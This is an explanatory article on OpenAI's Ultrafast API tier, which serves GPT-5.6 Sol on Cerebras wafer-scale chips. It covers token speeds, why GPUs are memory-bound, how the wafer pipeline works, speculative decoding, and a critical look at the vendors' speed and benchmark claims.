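# OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips

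## What OpenAI launched in August 2026

Ultrafast is a service tier of the OpenAI API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. It runs GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that OpenAI released in July 2026, on chips from Cerebras Systems, a Californian company that makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the announcement of 13 August, gives the tier's speed as up to 750 output tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of Standard, OpenAI's ordinary tier.

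At first, only a small group of customers could use Ultrafast mode. Others could fill in a form, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, where OpenAI said it would choose customers based on how well their work suited the tier and how much capacity it had. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's vice-president for compute strategy, said in a Cerebras press release (2026) that OpenAI was also starting small to learn where the extra speed was valuable to customers, and would use what it learned to expand the service.

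Ultrafast is a new way to serve an existing model, as The Next Web described it in *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster*. A buyer therefore needs to know what 750 tokens per second means in practice and whether the fast model is the same as the slow one.

### Tokens and output speed

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasoning model, meaning that it can work through a problem in writing before it answers. Users don't see these reasoning tokens, but OpenAI counts and bills them as output, so a two-line reply may use thousands of tokens.

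The model handles each request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt. In the second, decode, it writes the answer, normally one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that the model writes for one request once it has begun to answer. OpenAI's figure of 750 tokens per second is an output speed, so it does not measure how much text the service can produce for all its customers at once.

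Engineers time the two stages separately. Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, defines time to first token as the delay between sending a request and getting the first token back. That delay covers prefill and any queueing. Total latency runs from sending the request to receiving the last token. To a good approximation:

total latency = time to first token + (output tokens ÷ output speed)

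OpenAI's announcement didn't include Standard's speed, but dividing Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second by the 14-fold speedup gives about 54. 机器之心's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, put it at about 53. At 54 tokens per second, a 3,000-token answer (about 2,250 words) takes 56 seconds, compared with 4 seconds at 750. The time per token falls from about 19 milliseconds to a little over one. The longest response GPT-5.6 Sol allows, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists as 128,000 tokens, would take about 40 minutes at Standard speed and just under three at Ultrafast speed.

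Those times leave out the wait for the first token. If that wait is two seconds on either tier, the 3,000-token answer takes 58 seconds on the slower tier and 6 on the faster one, a gain of a bit under tenfold. At ordinary speeds the wait hardly matters. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Latency optimization*, says that writing output is almost always the slowest step, and that halving the output may halve the latency while halving the prompt may save only 1–5%. But once the model writes 14 times faster, any step that doesn't speed up takes a larger share of the total time.

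Both headline numbers are also maximums, since OpenAI wrote "up to" before each and gave no average. Cerebras' own posts carry a notice that the improvement over GPUs, the processors that usually run such models, may vary with the workload, configuration and date. Comparisons with rival models call for the same caution. Cerebras said in its launch post, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), that Ultrafast runs 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode. It took the Anthropic models' speeds from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. If Cerebras used 750 tokens per second for Ultrafast, the two Anthropic models were writing at about 68 and 150 tokens per second, and Cerebras was comparing its own maximum with speeds reported by another firm.

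### Agents and service tiers

Waiting four seconds instead of 56 is pleasant for a person who wants one answer, but the difference matters more for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reading their results. In a technical post of 27 August, Cerebras (2026) described how an agent reads the task, reasons about it, writes code, tests it, decides what to do next, and repeats the process until the work is ready to hand back. A complex task can involve many separate requests to the model, and when each step has to wait for the one before it, the delays add up.

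An agent that takes 20 steps and writes 3,000 tokens at each would spend nearly 19 minutes writing at 54 tokens per second, and 80 seconds at 750. It also has to wait for its tools, and a faster chip for the model doesn't shorten that wait. The speedup on a real task therefore has to be measured, and will normally be less than 14 times.

Service tiers offer the same model at different speeds and prices. Customers choose a tier for each request with the `service_tier` field, or set a default for a whole project. Fast is between Standard and Ultrafast, and runs at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. If all of that gain goes into output speed, Fast would write the 3,000-token answer in about 22 seconds.

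Ultrafast is unrelated to GPT-5.6's ultra setting, despite the similar name. With ultra, several agents (four by default) work on parts of a task in parallel, which uses more tokens but gives better results and finishes sooner. Ultrafast makes the model write faster without changing the number of agents.

### From the June promise to the August preview

OpenAI announced the Cerebras version's speed and limited access seven weeks before the August preview. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced the model to a small group of trusted partners, a restriction the company said the US government had asked for. The post also promised that the model would run on Cerebras hardware from July at up to 750 tokens per second, with access limited at first to selected customers while capacity grew.

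OpenAI then made the model generally available on 9 July to users of ChatGPT, the API and Codex, its coding agent. The announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), listed prices and settings but did not mention a Cerebras service among the ways to get the model.

OpenAI did not publicly launch Ultrafast in July. Cerebras dates one benchmark run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast to 10 July, the day after the model's general release, and another to 31 July. The system was therefore already running, and the hardware may not have been the obstacle. On 30 July OpenAI renamed its existing faster tier from Priority processing to Fast and raised its speed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Ultrafast preview followed on 13 August.

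The public launch came about two weeks after OpenAI's July target. But in June OpenAI had promised access only for select customers, and on 13 August it wrote that it had already been testing the tier with an initial group of companies. It did not say when those tests began, but some of those customers may well have had the service in July.

### GPT-5.6 Sol among OpenAI's models

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed how it names its models. The number now indicates the generation, and the word after it indicates a capability level that can carry over to later generations. Sol was the flagship, Terra the middle tier, and Luna the cheapest. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. OpenAI reported scores of 58.9 for Sol, 55 for Terra and 51.2 for Luna on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score.

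In August, OpenAI called Sol "our most intelligent model", comparing it only with OpenAI's other models. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 on that index, a point higher than Sol, but OpenAI said that Sol finished the tasks in 61% less time and at about half the estimated cost.

Ultrafast drew interest mostly because it sped up Sol, the model at the top of OpenAI's range. Customers could already buy faster answers, but usually from a weaker model. OpenAI's latency guide names model size as the main influence on speed and suggests smaller models to developers who want faster answers, with longer prompts, more examples or further training to make up for some of the lost quality. In July, OpenAI described Luna as the fastest of the three models. Ultrafast gave the largest speed increase to Sol, so customers in the preview no longer had to step down to Luna for quick answers.

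Sol remained OpenAI's top model for three more weeks. On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, at first only to customers in its Daybreak security program, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had deployed to date. On the same day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted Artificial Analysis's first results, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index and Astra led by two points on a separate index for coding agents (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* now also lists a GPT-6.1 Sol, with performance close to Astra's at a lower cost. Because OpenAI later extended Ultrafast to newer models, "Sol on Ultrafast" may not mean GPT-5.6 Sol.

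### What the companies say stayed the same

Cerebras made the fullest statement that the model is unchanged. In its 27 August post, it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol on its chips has the same architecture, weights, precision, context configuration and reasoning settings as the model on OpenAI's standard endpoint, and that only the hardware differs. It also said that the model is not a smaller, distilled or quantized version.

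The architecture is the model's design, meaning the number and kind of layers each token passes through. The weights are the learned numbers in those layers, and precision is how many bits the computer uses for each one. Cerebras did not define "context configuration", but it presumably means how much text the model can consider at once, which is 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard service. The reasoning settings, which range from none to max, control how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

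To distil a model, engineers train a smaller one to imitate the larger one's answers. The smaller model has fewer weights, so the chip reads less data per token and can generate text faster, but the smaller model seldom matches the original on everything. To quantize a model, engineers round each weight to fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8, for instance, halves the data the chip must read. The rounding introduces small errors, which may change the answers.

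Both are common ways to make a model faster, and a company could do either and keep the model's name. A customer who sees only the answers would have trouble telling. If Cerebras had reached 750 tokens per second in either of these ways, the comparison with Standard would be between two different models, and much of the extra speed would have been gained by lowering quality.

There is little reason to doubt the statement, but the itemized list comes from Cerebras, which sells the hardware. OpenAI was less specific in August, when it wrote that it was bringing its most intelligent model to the new tier and that speed no longer requires giving up intelligence. "The same precision" also means only the same as on Standard. Cerebras did not say what precision Standard uses, so the statement does not rule out rounding that both tiers share. That hardly matters to somebody choosing between the two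 tiers, because any such rounding would affect both alike.

Cerebras also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on both tiers on 31 July, at the same reasoning setting, using GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models. It reported no loss of quality on Ultrafast, but this was again the seller's own test. A customer with access to both tiers can repeat it on a small scale by sending the same prompts to each at the same reasoning setting and grading the answers without knowing which tier produced them.

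## How Cerebras chips generate 750 tokens per second

If Sol is the same model on both tiers, Ultrafast's extra speed has to come from the chips and how the companies run them. The chips help mainly because of their memory. A processor has to read an enormous number of weights to generate each token, and on a GPU the reading takes far longer than the arithmetic.

### Why GPUs wait for memory

A language model is a stack of layers. To produce a token, the processor takes a list of numbers that represents the latest token, multiplies it by the first layer's weights, passes the result to the second layer, and continues through the last layer. These intermediate results, called activations, are small. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fast text generation with GPUs, puts them at 4 to 8 kilobytes per token for most leading models. The weights of a large model take up hundreds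 of gigabytes or more.

Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts to reduce the number of weights the hardware must read for each token. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). The speed of such a model depends on the number of active parameters, but the hardware still needs enough memory for all its parameters.

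A GPU keeps the weights in HBM, in memory chips beside the processor. The processor's own memory is too small to hold them, so it has to fetch them again for every token. For a single request on one GPU, that sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates the speed limit for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 14 GB. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, reads about 2 terabytes per second, so reading the weights for each token takes at least 7 milliseconds, which limits a single reply to about 145 tokens per second. The A100's arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000 tokens per second, so nearly all of that capacity sits idle while the GPU waits for data.

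OpenAI has not published Sol's size, so any such calculation for Sol is only an illustration. This one uses an unconfirmed outside estimate of 3 trillion parameters, 150 billion of them active, in 70 layers. It assumes one byte per weight, so generating each token requires reading 150 GB of weights. Nvidia's B200 GPU has 192 GB of HBM and reads it at 8 terabytes per second, according to the 2026 review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. At that rate, reading 150 GB takes about 19 milliseconds, which allows about 53 tokens per second.

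This estimate matches Standard's speed almost exactly, but only by coincidence. Three terabytes of weights need at least 16 B200s, and splitting the reading among several GPUs makes a reply faster than the estimate. OpenAI also serves many customers on the same GPUs, which makes each reply slower.

### Why serving more users doesn't speed up a reply

Providers share a GPU among customers by batching their requests. The GPU reads a block of weights once and uses it to compute the next token of every request in the batch before reading the next block. With 64 requests in the batch, one pass through the weights produces 64 tokens instead of one, and the customers split the cost of reading the weights.

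But batching doesn't make any reply arrive sooner, because every request still has to wait for the full pass. Replies usually arrive later, because the GPU also has to read each request's KV cache, a store of intermediate results for its context. In a mixture-of-experts model, the requests also use different experts, so the GPU has to read more of the weights for a bigger batch. When Taneja and colleagues increased the batch from one request to 256 on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, the time per token rose more than 3.5-fold for both models they tried, though total output rose by up to about 70 times.

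*Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the choice between large and small batches to running a bus or a Ferrari. A provider can sell a faster tier on its existing GPUs by making the batches smaller, but then fewer customers share the cost of each pass through the model.

### Why more GPUs bring smaller and smaller gains

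To make one reply much faster, a provider has to read the weights faster, which it can do by using the combined bandwidth of several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits every layer into slices and puts one on each GPU, so eight GPUs can read a layer in about an eighth of the time. Each GPU then has only part of the result, so the GPUs have to exchange their parts and add them up before they can continue. This step is called an all-reduce, and a layer normally needs two.

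Taneja and colleagues timed one all-reduce on eight H200s at 5.11 microseconds. The GPUs spent more than half of that time waiting for one another rather than moving data. These waits add up. In the paper's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, a token took 2.73 milliseconds on one GPU and 1.43 on eight. The eight GPUs had eight times the bandwidth of one but ran the model less than twice as fast, and all-reduces took up 30% of the 1.43 milliseconds.

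The 70-layer example would need 140 all-reduces per token. At 5.11 microseconds each, they would take 0.72 milliseconds, more than half of the 1.33 milliseconds available per token at 750 tokens per second. Reading 150 GB in the remaining time would require about 30 B200s at full bandwidth, and an all-reduce among 30 GPUs is likely to take longer than one among eight.

Cerebras writes that there is a crossover point, beyond which adding GPUs makes the model slower. That is right in principle, but the point may be further off than a buyer would guess from Cerebras's account. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a theoretical study from Nvidia, modelled the time per token like this:

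time per token = the longer of (computing time, memory time) + waiting time for synchronization

For Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, they calculated 86 tokens per second on 8 chips with HBM, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. Sixteen times as many chips gave nine times the speed, and speed was still increasing at 128 chips. They concluded that chips with this generation of memory couldn't reach 1,000 tokens per second on models of that size with long contexts.

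By this estimate, GPUs could reach 750 tokens per second, but not much more. The estimate is generous because it leaves out software delays and assumes that 128 chips can synchronize in 1.5 microseconds. In a measurement, eight chips took 5.11 microseconds, though Taneja and colleagues found a way to cut that to 2.44.

Better software has probably already raised the limit on GPU speed. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, ask whether TileRT, a program for running models on Nvidia GPUs, can compete with Cerebras. *Two Leaps to 1000 Tokens/s on a 1T-Parameter Model*, by TileRT's developers, describes how they removed the short pauses between operations. Their account is hard to reconcile with the view of Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, that GPUs of the B200's generation reach at most 200 tokens per second for each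 user, and about 100 under a realistic load. The lower numbers may better reflect the speeds providers can afford to offer many customers. But they don't show that only a wafer can generate text this fast, and OpenAI later used Nvidia chips for Ultrafast on newer models.

### A processor made from a whole wafer

Chip makers print many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer and then cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. Its Wafer-Scale Engine 3, or WSE-3, is a grid of 84 identical blocks, with wiring across the lines where a manufacturer would normally cut. Cerebras switches on 900,000 of the wafer's 970,000 small cores, so it can route around the defects that any piece of silicon this large will have.

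SRAM takes up half of the wafer's area. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, describes each core as having about 48 kilobytes of it. The cores have 44 GB in total. Each core can directly read only its own memory, but it can do so almost instantly, and all the cores can read at the same time. Their combined memory bandwidth is 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times that of a B200.

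| | Nvidia B200 | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 192 GB of HBM | 44 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |
| Arithmetic at 16 bits | about 2.25 petaflops | about 15.6 petaflops |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 900 GB/s | 150 GB/s |
| Power | about 1 kW | about 25 kW |

The WSE-3 uses as much power as 25 B200s but can do only about as much arithmetic as seven. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops, but Xie and colleagues point out that this figure applies only if the chip skips seven of every eight operations, so they divide it by eight. The WSE-3 also has less memory than a single B200 and a much slower connection to neighbouring chips. Its advantage is memory bandwidth, which is what decode needs.

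At 21 petabytes per second, reading the example's 150 GB takes about 7 microseconds, compared with 19 milliseconds on the B200. This assumes the best case, in which every core has weights to read. In the layout that He and colleagues use, different experts sit on different groups of cores, and the example's model uses only 5% of its weights for each token. If only 5% of the cores were reading at any moment, the time would rise to about 140 microseconds. That is still only about a tenth of the 1.33 milliseconds available, so reading the weights no longer limits the speed.

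### How a token travels from wafer to wafer

Each wafer holds 44 GB, so three terabytes of weights require at least 69 wafers. Each wafer is in its own CS-3, the computer that Cerebras builds around the WSE-3. Cerebras says that it splits Sol between layers and keeps each group of layers on its own wafer. To generate a token, the wafer with the first layers computes its result and sends the activations to the next wafer, which does the same. The last wafer produces the token, and the process starts again at the first wafer for the next token.

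The weights stay in place throughout generation. The wafer's external connection carries only 150 GB per second, so loading a new set of weights would take about 0.3 seconds, long enough to generate 220 tokens at Ultrafast speed. Sending eight kilobytes of activations at that rate takes a twentieth of a microsecond. Xie and colleagues explain that the slow connection also rules out tensor parallelism between wafers, because the wafers would have to exchange partial results at every layer. Cores within a wafer do split up a layer and combine their results, but they communicate over the wafer's much faster internal wiring.

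Engineers also use pipelines with GPUs, usually to fit a large model or serve more people. A pipeline doesn't speed up a single reply on either kind of chip, because the stages work one after another and only one reads weights for that reply at a time. Cerebras's pipeline provides enough memory for the model, and replies are fast because each wafer has plenty of bandwidth on its own.

In the example, each of the 70 layers takes up 42.9 GB, which almost fills a wafer. Splitting the model only between layers therefore takes 70 wafers rather than 69. At two bytes per weight, a layer would no longer fit on one wafer. In August, Xie and colleagues wrote that Cerebras had not needed to split any single expert between wafers, even for Sol, and that the network between wafers was too slow to spread a layer's experts over several wafers. If they are right, and if the outside estimate is about right,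 Cerebras must store Sol at roughly one byte per weight or less.

Cerebras has said more about Kimi K2.6, which it began serving to businesses in May. Cerebras (2026) wrote that it stores the weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, and does the arithmetic at 16 bits. At that size, the model's trillion weights take up about 500 GB and need 12 wafers. According to VentureBeat, the system has about 20 wafers and keeps all the experts of a layer on the same one. Much of the extra space probably goes to KV caches. If Sol had the example's 3 trillion weights at one byte each and Cerebras left the same proportion of extra space, it would need about 120 wafers.

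### What takes up the remaining time

At 750 tokens per second, each token has 1.33 milliseconds to pass through all 70 layers, or 19 microseconds per layer. Reading a layer's share of the weights at full bandwidth takes about a tenth of a microsecond, so almost all of the time must go to computing and passing results around.

At 750 tokens per second, each token takes about 1.33 milliseconds, and part of that time is spent sending activations between wafers. Xie and colleagues put the delay at 5 microseconds per trip for CS-3 systems, which connect through ordinary Ethernet switches. The activations are so small that more bandwidth would hardly help. With one layer per wafer, a token makes 70 trips, counting the return to the first wafer. The trips take 0.35 milliseconds in total, about a quarter of the time per token, which leaves about 14 microseconds per layer for work on the wafer.

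Distance also adds delay on the wafer, because each core has direct links only to its neighbours in a grid of 762 by 1,172, and results have to pass from core to core. He and colleagues estimate that a broadcast along the grid takes 100 to 1,000 clock cycles. Getting the next instruction from the host computer, which is outside the wafer, takes about 7,000 cycles, and a single token requires hundreds of such decisions, for instance about which expert to use. When the researchers left these decisions to the host, the decisions took up 65 to 78% of the time per token. Their system, MeshRT, works out in advance how each core should respond to each kind of decision, so the wafer can continue without the host.

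With that system running on real WSE-3s, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, generated 2,770 tokens per second for one user. That is 361 microseconds per token, or 15 microseconds for each of the model's 24 layers. For GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, He and colleagues timed the parts on two wafers and projected 1,647 tokens per second for the whole model, or 17 microseconds per layer. Both are close to the 19 microseconds in the example. We can't confirm how Sol runs from this comparison, because these models are far smaller, the contexts were only 4,000 tokens long, and Cerebras uses its own software. But the results suggest that 750 tokens per second is realistic for a model with about 70 layers.

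These delays can use up much of the wafer's advantage. *WaferLLM* (2025) compared Cerebras's previous chip, the WSE-2, with Nvidia's A100 and found the wafer 606 times faster at multiplying weights by activations, the basic operation of decode, but only 38 times faster at decode as a whole. The paper attributed the gap to limitations in Cerebras's software and hardware, and to model designs that didn't suit the wafer. Davies and colleagues found much the same in theory. Doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth of HBM made replies much faster, but each further increase helped less because synchronization became the main source of delay.

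### Keeping the wafers busy

A model can't start on a new token until it has finished the last one, so a single request occupies only one wafer at a time. If a 70-wafer pipeline handled just one request, each wafer would work only a seventieth of the time. To keep them all busy, Cerebras needs at least 70 requests in progress, each at a different point in the model. James Wang, Cerebras's director of product marketing, compared this to people queuing for bagels when he described the Kimi system to VentureBeat.

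A full pipeline slows each request only slightly, because the requests use different wafers. Seventy requests at 750 tokens per second would give 52,500 tokens per second in total. In tests by He and colleagues, pipelining raised total decode output by a factor of 5.5 to 30, more than any other technique they tried.

Cerebras can also batch several requests at each stage, but as on GPUs, this trades each user's speed for total output. On GPT-OSS-20B, the largest total output in the MeshRT tests was about 173,000 tokens per second, up from 65,000 with one request per stage, but each user's speed fell from 2,770 tokens per second to 910. Neither OpenAI nor Cerebras has said how many requests share a stage on Ultrafast. Xie and colleagues believe that a CS-3 system can reach 2,000 tokens per second on frontier models. If they are right, OpenAI and Cerebras may have chosen 750 to serve more customers.

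Every request in progress also takes up memory. For each token of context, each layer computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses whenever it writes a later token. The model stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the context and the number of requests. On a GPU, the cache sits in HBM alongside the weights, but on a wafer the two have to share 44 GB of SRAM.

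Davies and colleagues calculated that one request with a context of 64,000 tokens needs 15.75 GB of KV cache on Llama 3 405B. If Sol needs the same amount, the 70 wafers in the example would have room for only five such requests at one byte per weight, because storing the model leaves about 80 GB. The pipeline needs 70 requests, so the example as it stands would be a poor way to run a service. At half a byte per weight, the wafers would have nearly 1.6 TB left, enough for about 100 requests. Sol may be smaller than the estimate, its weights may take fewer bits, or its KV cache may be more compact than Llama's, as it is in many recent models.

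Cerebras can also move caches off the wafer. Each CS-3 comes with a separate computer that has 6 terabytes of ordinary memory to store them, according to Xie and colleagues. But the transfers go through the wafer's slow external connection and take several milliseconds, enough time to generate several tokens at Ultrafast speed.

Long contexts are common in the work that Ultrafast is meant for. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of about 96,000 tokens, with almost half of the requests above 128,000. They estimated in August that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need at least 20 wafers to run with a context of a million tokens, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Because long contexts need so many wafers, they expected OpenAI to limit Sol to 256,000 tokens on Cerebras chips, about a quarter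 of what Standard allows. Eight days later, Cerebras wrote that the context configuration was the same as on Standard, so the prediction was wrong unless Cerebras meant something other than the maximum length.

Researchers disagree about whether wafers are an expensive way to produce tokens. Davies and colleagues modelled a hypothetical wafer with 11 GB of SRAM and found it nearly ten times less cost-effective than HBM chips when users accepted slow replies. A study by He and colleagues compared real WSE-3s with enough H200s to use about the same power. When both were set up to maximize total output, the wafers produced 1.2 to 2.3 times as much as the H200s on three models and 0.58 times as much on a fourth. Those tests used contexts of 4,000 tokens, which take up little of the SRAM. The wafers would probably do worse with the long contexts of coding agents.

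### Does Ultrafast use speculative decoding?

So far each token has needed its own trip through all the layers. Speculative decoding can get several tokens out of one trip. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, and then adds one token of its own. If the large model accepts each guess with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the draft model makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is:

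(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If the draft model guesses three tokens and each has a 70% chance of acceptance, each pass produces about 2.5 tokens on average. The 70-layer example could then reach 750 tokens per second with 300 passes per second. Each pass could take 3.3 milliseconds, or 48 microseconds per layer instead of 19. These figures leave out the time the draft model needs, which reduces the gain.

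The technique would be consistent with Cerebras's statement that it runs the same model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that the technique preserves the large model's probabilities for each token, so it changes the speed but not the quality.

Cerebras and OpenAI both use speculative decoding elsewhere. Cerebras names it as one reason Kimi K2.6 runs at 981 tokens per second on its wafers. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that Sol has its own draft model, which Sol helped to improve by running hundreds of experiments, and that the improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient. However, that post is mostly about GPUs and does not mention Ultrafast.

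Cerebras doesn't mention speculative decoding when it describes how it serves Sol. It says that the pipeline repeats "up to 750 times per second", which would mean one token per pass and no speculation, but this may be a loose explanation for a general audience. Cerebras probably does use speculative decoding for Sol, because a draft model for Sol already exists and Cerebras has used the technique on another very large model. Neither company has confirmed this.

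Customers would notice the difference mainly in how steady the speed is. A draft model guesses predictable text, such as routine code, more accurately than unusual text. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for serving models, found in tests on AMD's GPUs that speculative decoding's effect on speed varied with the model, the type of work and the number of guesses. If Ultrafast uses speculative decoding, some prompts will run well below 750 tokens per second even when the service isn't busy.

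### How much of the 14-fold gain comes from the wafer

OpenAI compares Ultrafast with Standard, a tier that presumably runs large batches to keep costs down. Part of the 14-fold gain may therefore come from giving each customer a larger share of the hardware, which OpenAI could also do with GPUs. The tests by He and colleagues help to separate this effect from that of the chip, since they ran the H200s both with large batches and with a larger share of the hardware for each user. The figures are tokens per second for one user, and those for the WSE-3 on the two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, are projections.

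| Model | H200, large batches | H200, set up for speed | WSE-3, set up for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 165 | 355 | 2,163 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 193 | 393 | 2,770 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 114 | 243 | 1,085 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 107 | 276 | 1,647 |

The wafers were 9.5 to 15 times faster than GPUs running large batches, a range that includes OpenAI's figure of 14, and 4.5 to 7 times faster than GPUs set up for speed. The H200s more than doubled their speed when the researchers stopped using large batches.

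OpenAI's Fast tier runs at up to 2.5 times Standard's speed, so Ultrafast is at most 5.6 times as fast as Fast. If Fast runs on GPUs, as seems likely, the 5.6-fold figure is a better measure of what the wafers add than the 14-fold figure. The gain is still large, and it fits what independent researchers measured on the same chip. The match is only rough, because the H200 is older than the B200 and OpenAI has not said which GPUs serve Sol or how large its batches are.

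The wafer's advantage is also limited to decode. During prefill, the model processes many prompt tokens together and uses each weight it reads for all of them, so its speed depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic rather than how fast it reads memory. In the MeshRT tests, with both systems set up for speed, the H200s processed prompts 1.3 to 2.3 times faster than the wafers. Cerebras's account of how it serves Sol covers only token generation. A task with long prompts and short answers will gain much less from Ultrafast than one with long answers.

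## How much faster whole tasks finish

OpenAI's 14-fold figure covers only output speed. The end-to-end speedup is the total time a task takes on one service divided by the total time on another, so it also includes time spent on prompts, tools and waiting. When Cerebras timed whole tasks, Ultrafast finished them 5.6 to 7 times as fast as the services Cerebras compared it with.

### How fast Standard and the rival models are

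OpenAI's launch figures put Standard at about 54 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis, which regularly times OpenAI's ordinary service, has mostly measured higher speeds. In early September, its *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* listed Sol at 69 to 75 tokens per second, depending on the reasoning setting. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* listed 58, also in September. By October the speed had risen to 102 in its *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*, and in late November Artificial Analysis recorded 104 to 122.

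| Date (2026) | Sol on Standard, tokens per second | 750 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| August, implied by OpenAI's launch figures | 54 | 14 |
| Early September | 69–75 | 10–11 |
| September, max setting | 58 | 13 |
| October, max setting | 102 | 7.4 |
| Late November | 104–122 | 6.1–7.2 |

"Up to 14 times" was a fair description in August, but by November 750 tokens per second was only six or seven times Standard's speed. Standard had probably become faster partly because customers had moved to newer models, leaving more hardware for each remaining request. By then, Artificial Analysis had marked GPT-5.6 Sol as deprecated and was recommending GPT-6 Sol. The gap may be smaller still, because the firm's newer definition of output speed includes the wait for the first token, which lowers Standard's measured speed.

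Cerebras's comparisons with Anthropic's models were reasonably accurate for August. Its 11-fold lead over Fable 5 implied that Fable 5 ran at about 68 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* showed 69 to 73 early that month, depending on the hosting company. Fable 5's speed had risen to 86 in November in Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Fable 5*, which would reduce the multiple to about 9.

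The "5x" for Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode implies 150 tokens per second. Anthropic's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 waitlist* describes fast mode as 2.5 times faster than the ordinary service, so ordinary Opus 4.8 would run at about 60 tokens per second, close to the speeds of Sol and Fable 5 at the time.

But a model that writes faster doesn't necessarily finish first, because models differ in how much they write. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported that Sol beat Opus 4.8 with 85% fewer output tokens. At equal output speeds, Opus would spend almost seven times as long writing. Comparing models by tokens per second can therefore greatly overstate or understate the difference in how long they take.

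### The exam run against Claude Fable 5

Cerebras's best-known test used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that mostly require PhD-level knowledge of fields such as chemistry, economics or literature. Cerebras ran Sol on Ultrafast through the exam in Codex on 10 July, and ran Claude Fable 5 through it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 13–15 July. Both models used xhigh reasoning, the second-highest setting on Sol. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, 7.0 times as long. Cerebras described the accuracy as comparable.

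That averages 16 seconds per question for Sol and 113 for Fable 5, if the questions ran one at a time. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter objected that 2,500 independent questions can easily run in parallel, so the total time depends mostly on how many the tester runs at once. The commenter would rather have known how long a single hard question took. Another replied that Cerebras's animation implied that the questions ran one at a time, and that it showed Sol solving one question in 3 seconds and Fable 5 in 27.

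The dates don't fit a run that took one question at a time. They cover three calendar days, or at most 72 hours, but Cerebras reported more than 78 hours for Fable 5 and called it "more than three days of continuous compute". Cerebras may have run some questions in parallel and added up their individual times, or it may have given the dates loosely. Adding up the times would be reasonable, because the ratio would still compare the average time per question, provided that running questions in parallel didn't slow one model more than the other.

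A bigger problem is that the test changed the model and the agent program along with the hardware. Sol and Fable 5 generate different amounts of text before answering. Codex and Claude Code give their models different instructions and tools, which also affects how long a question takes. Both models ran at "xhigh", but each company decides how much reasoning that label means.

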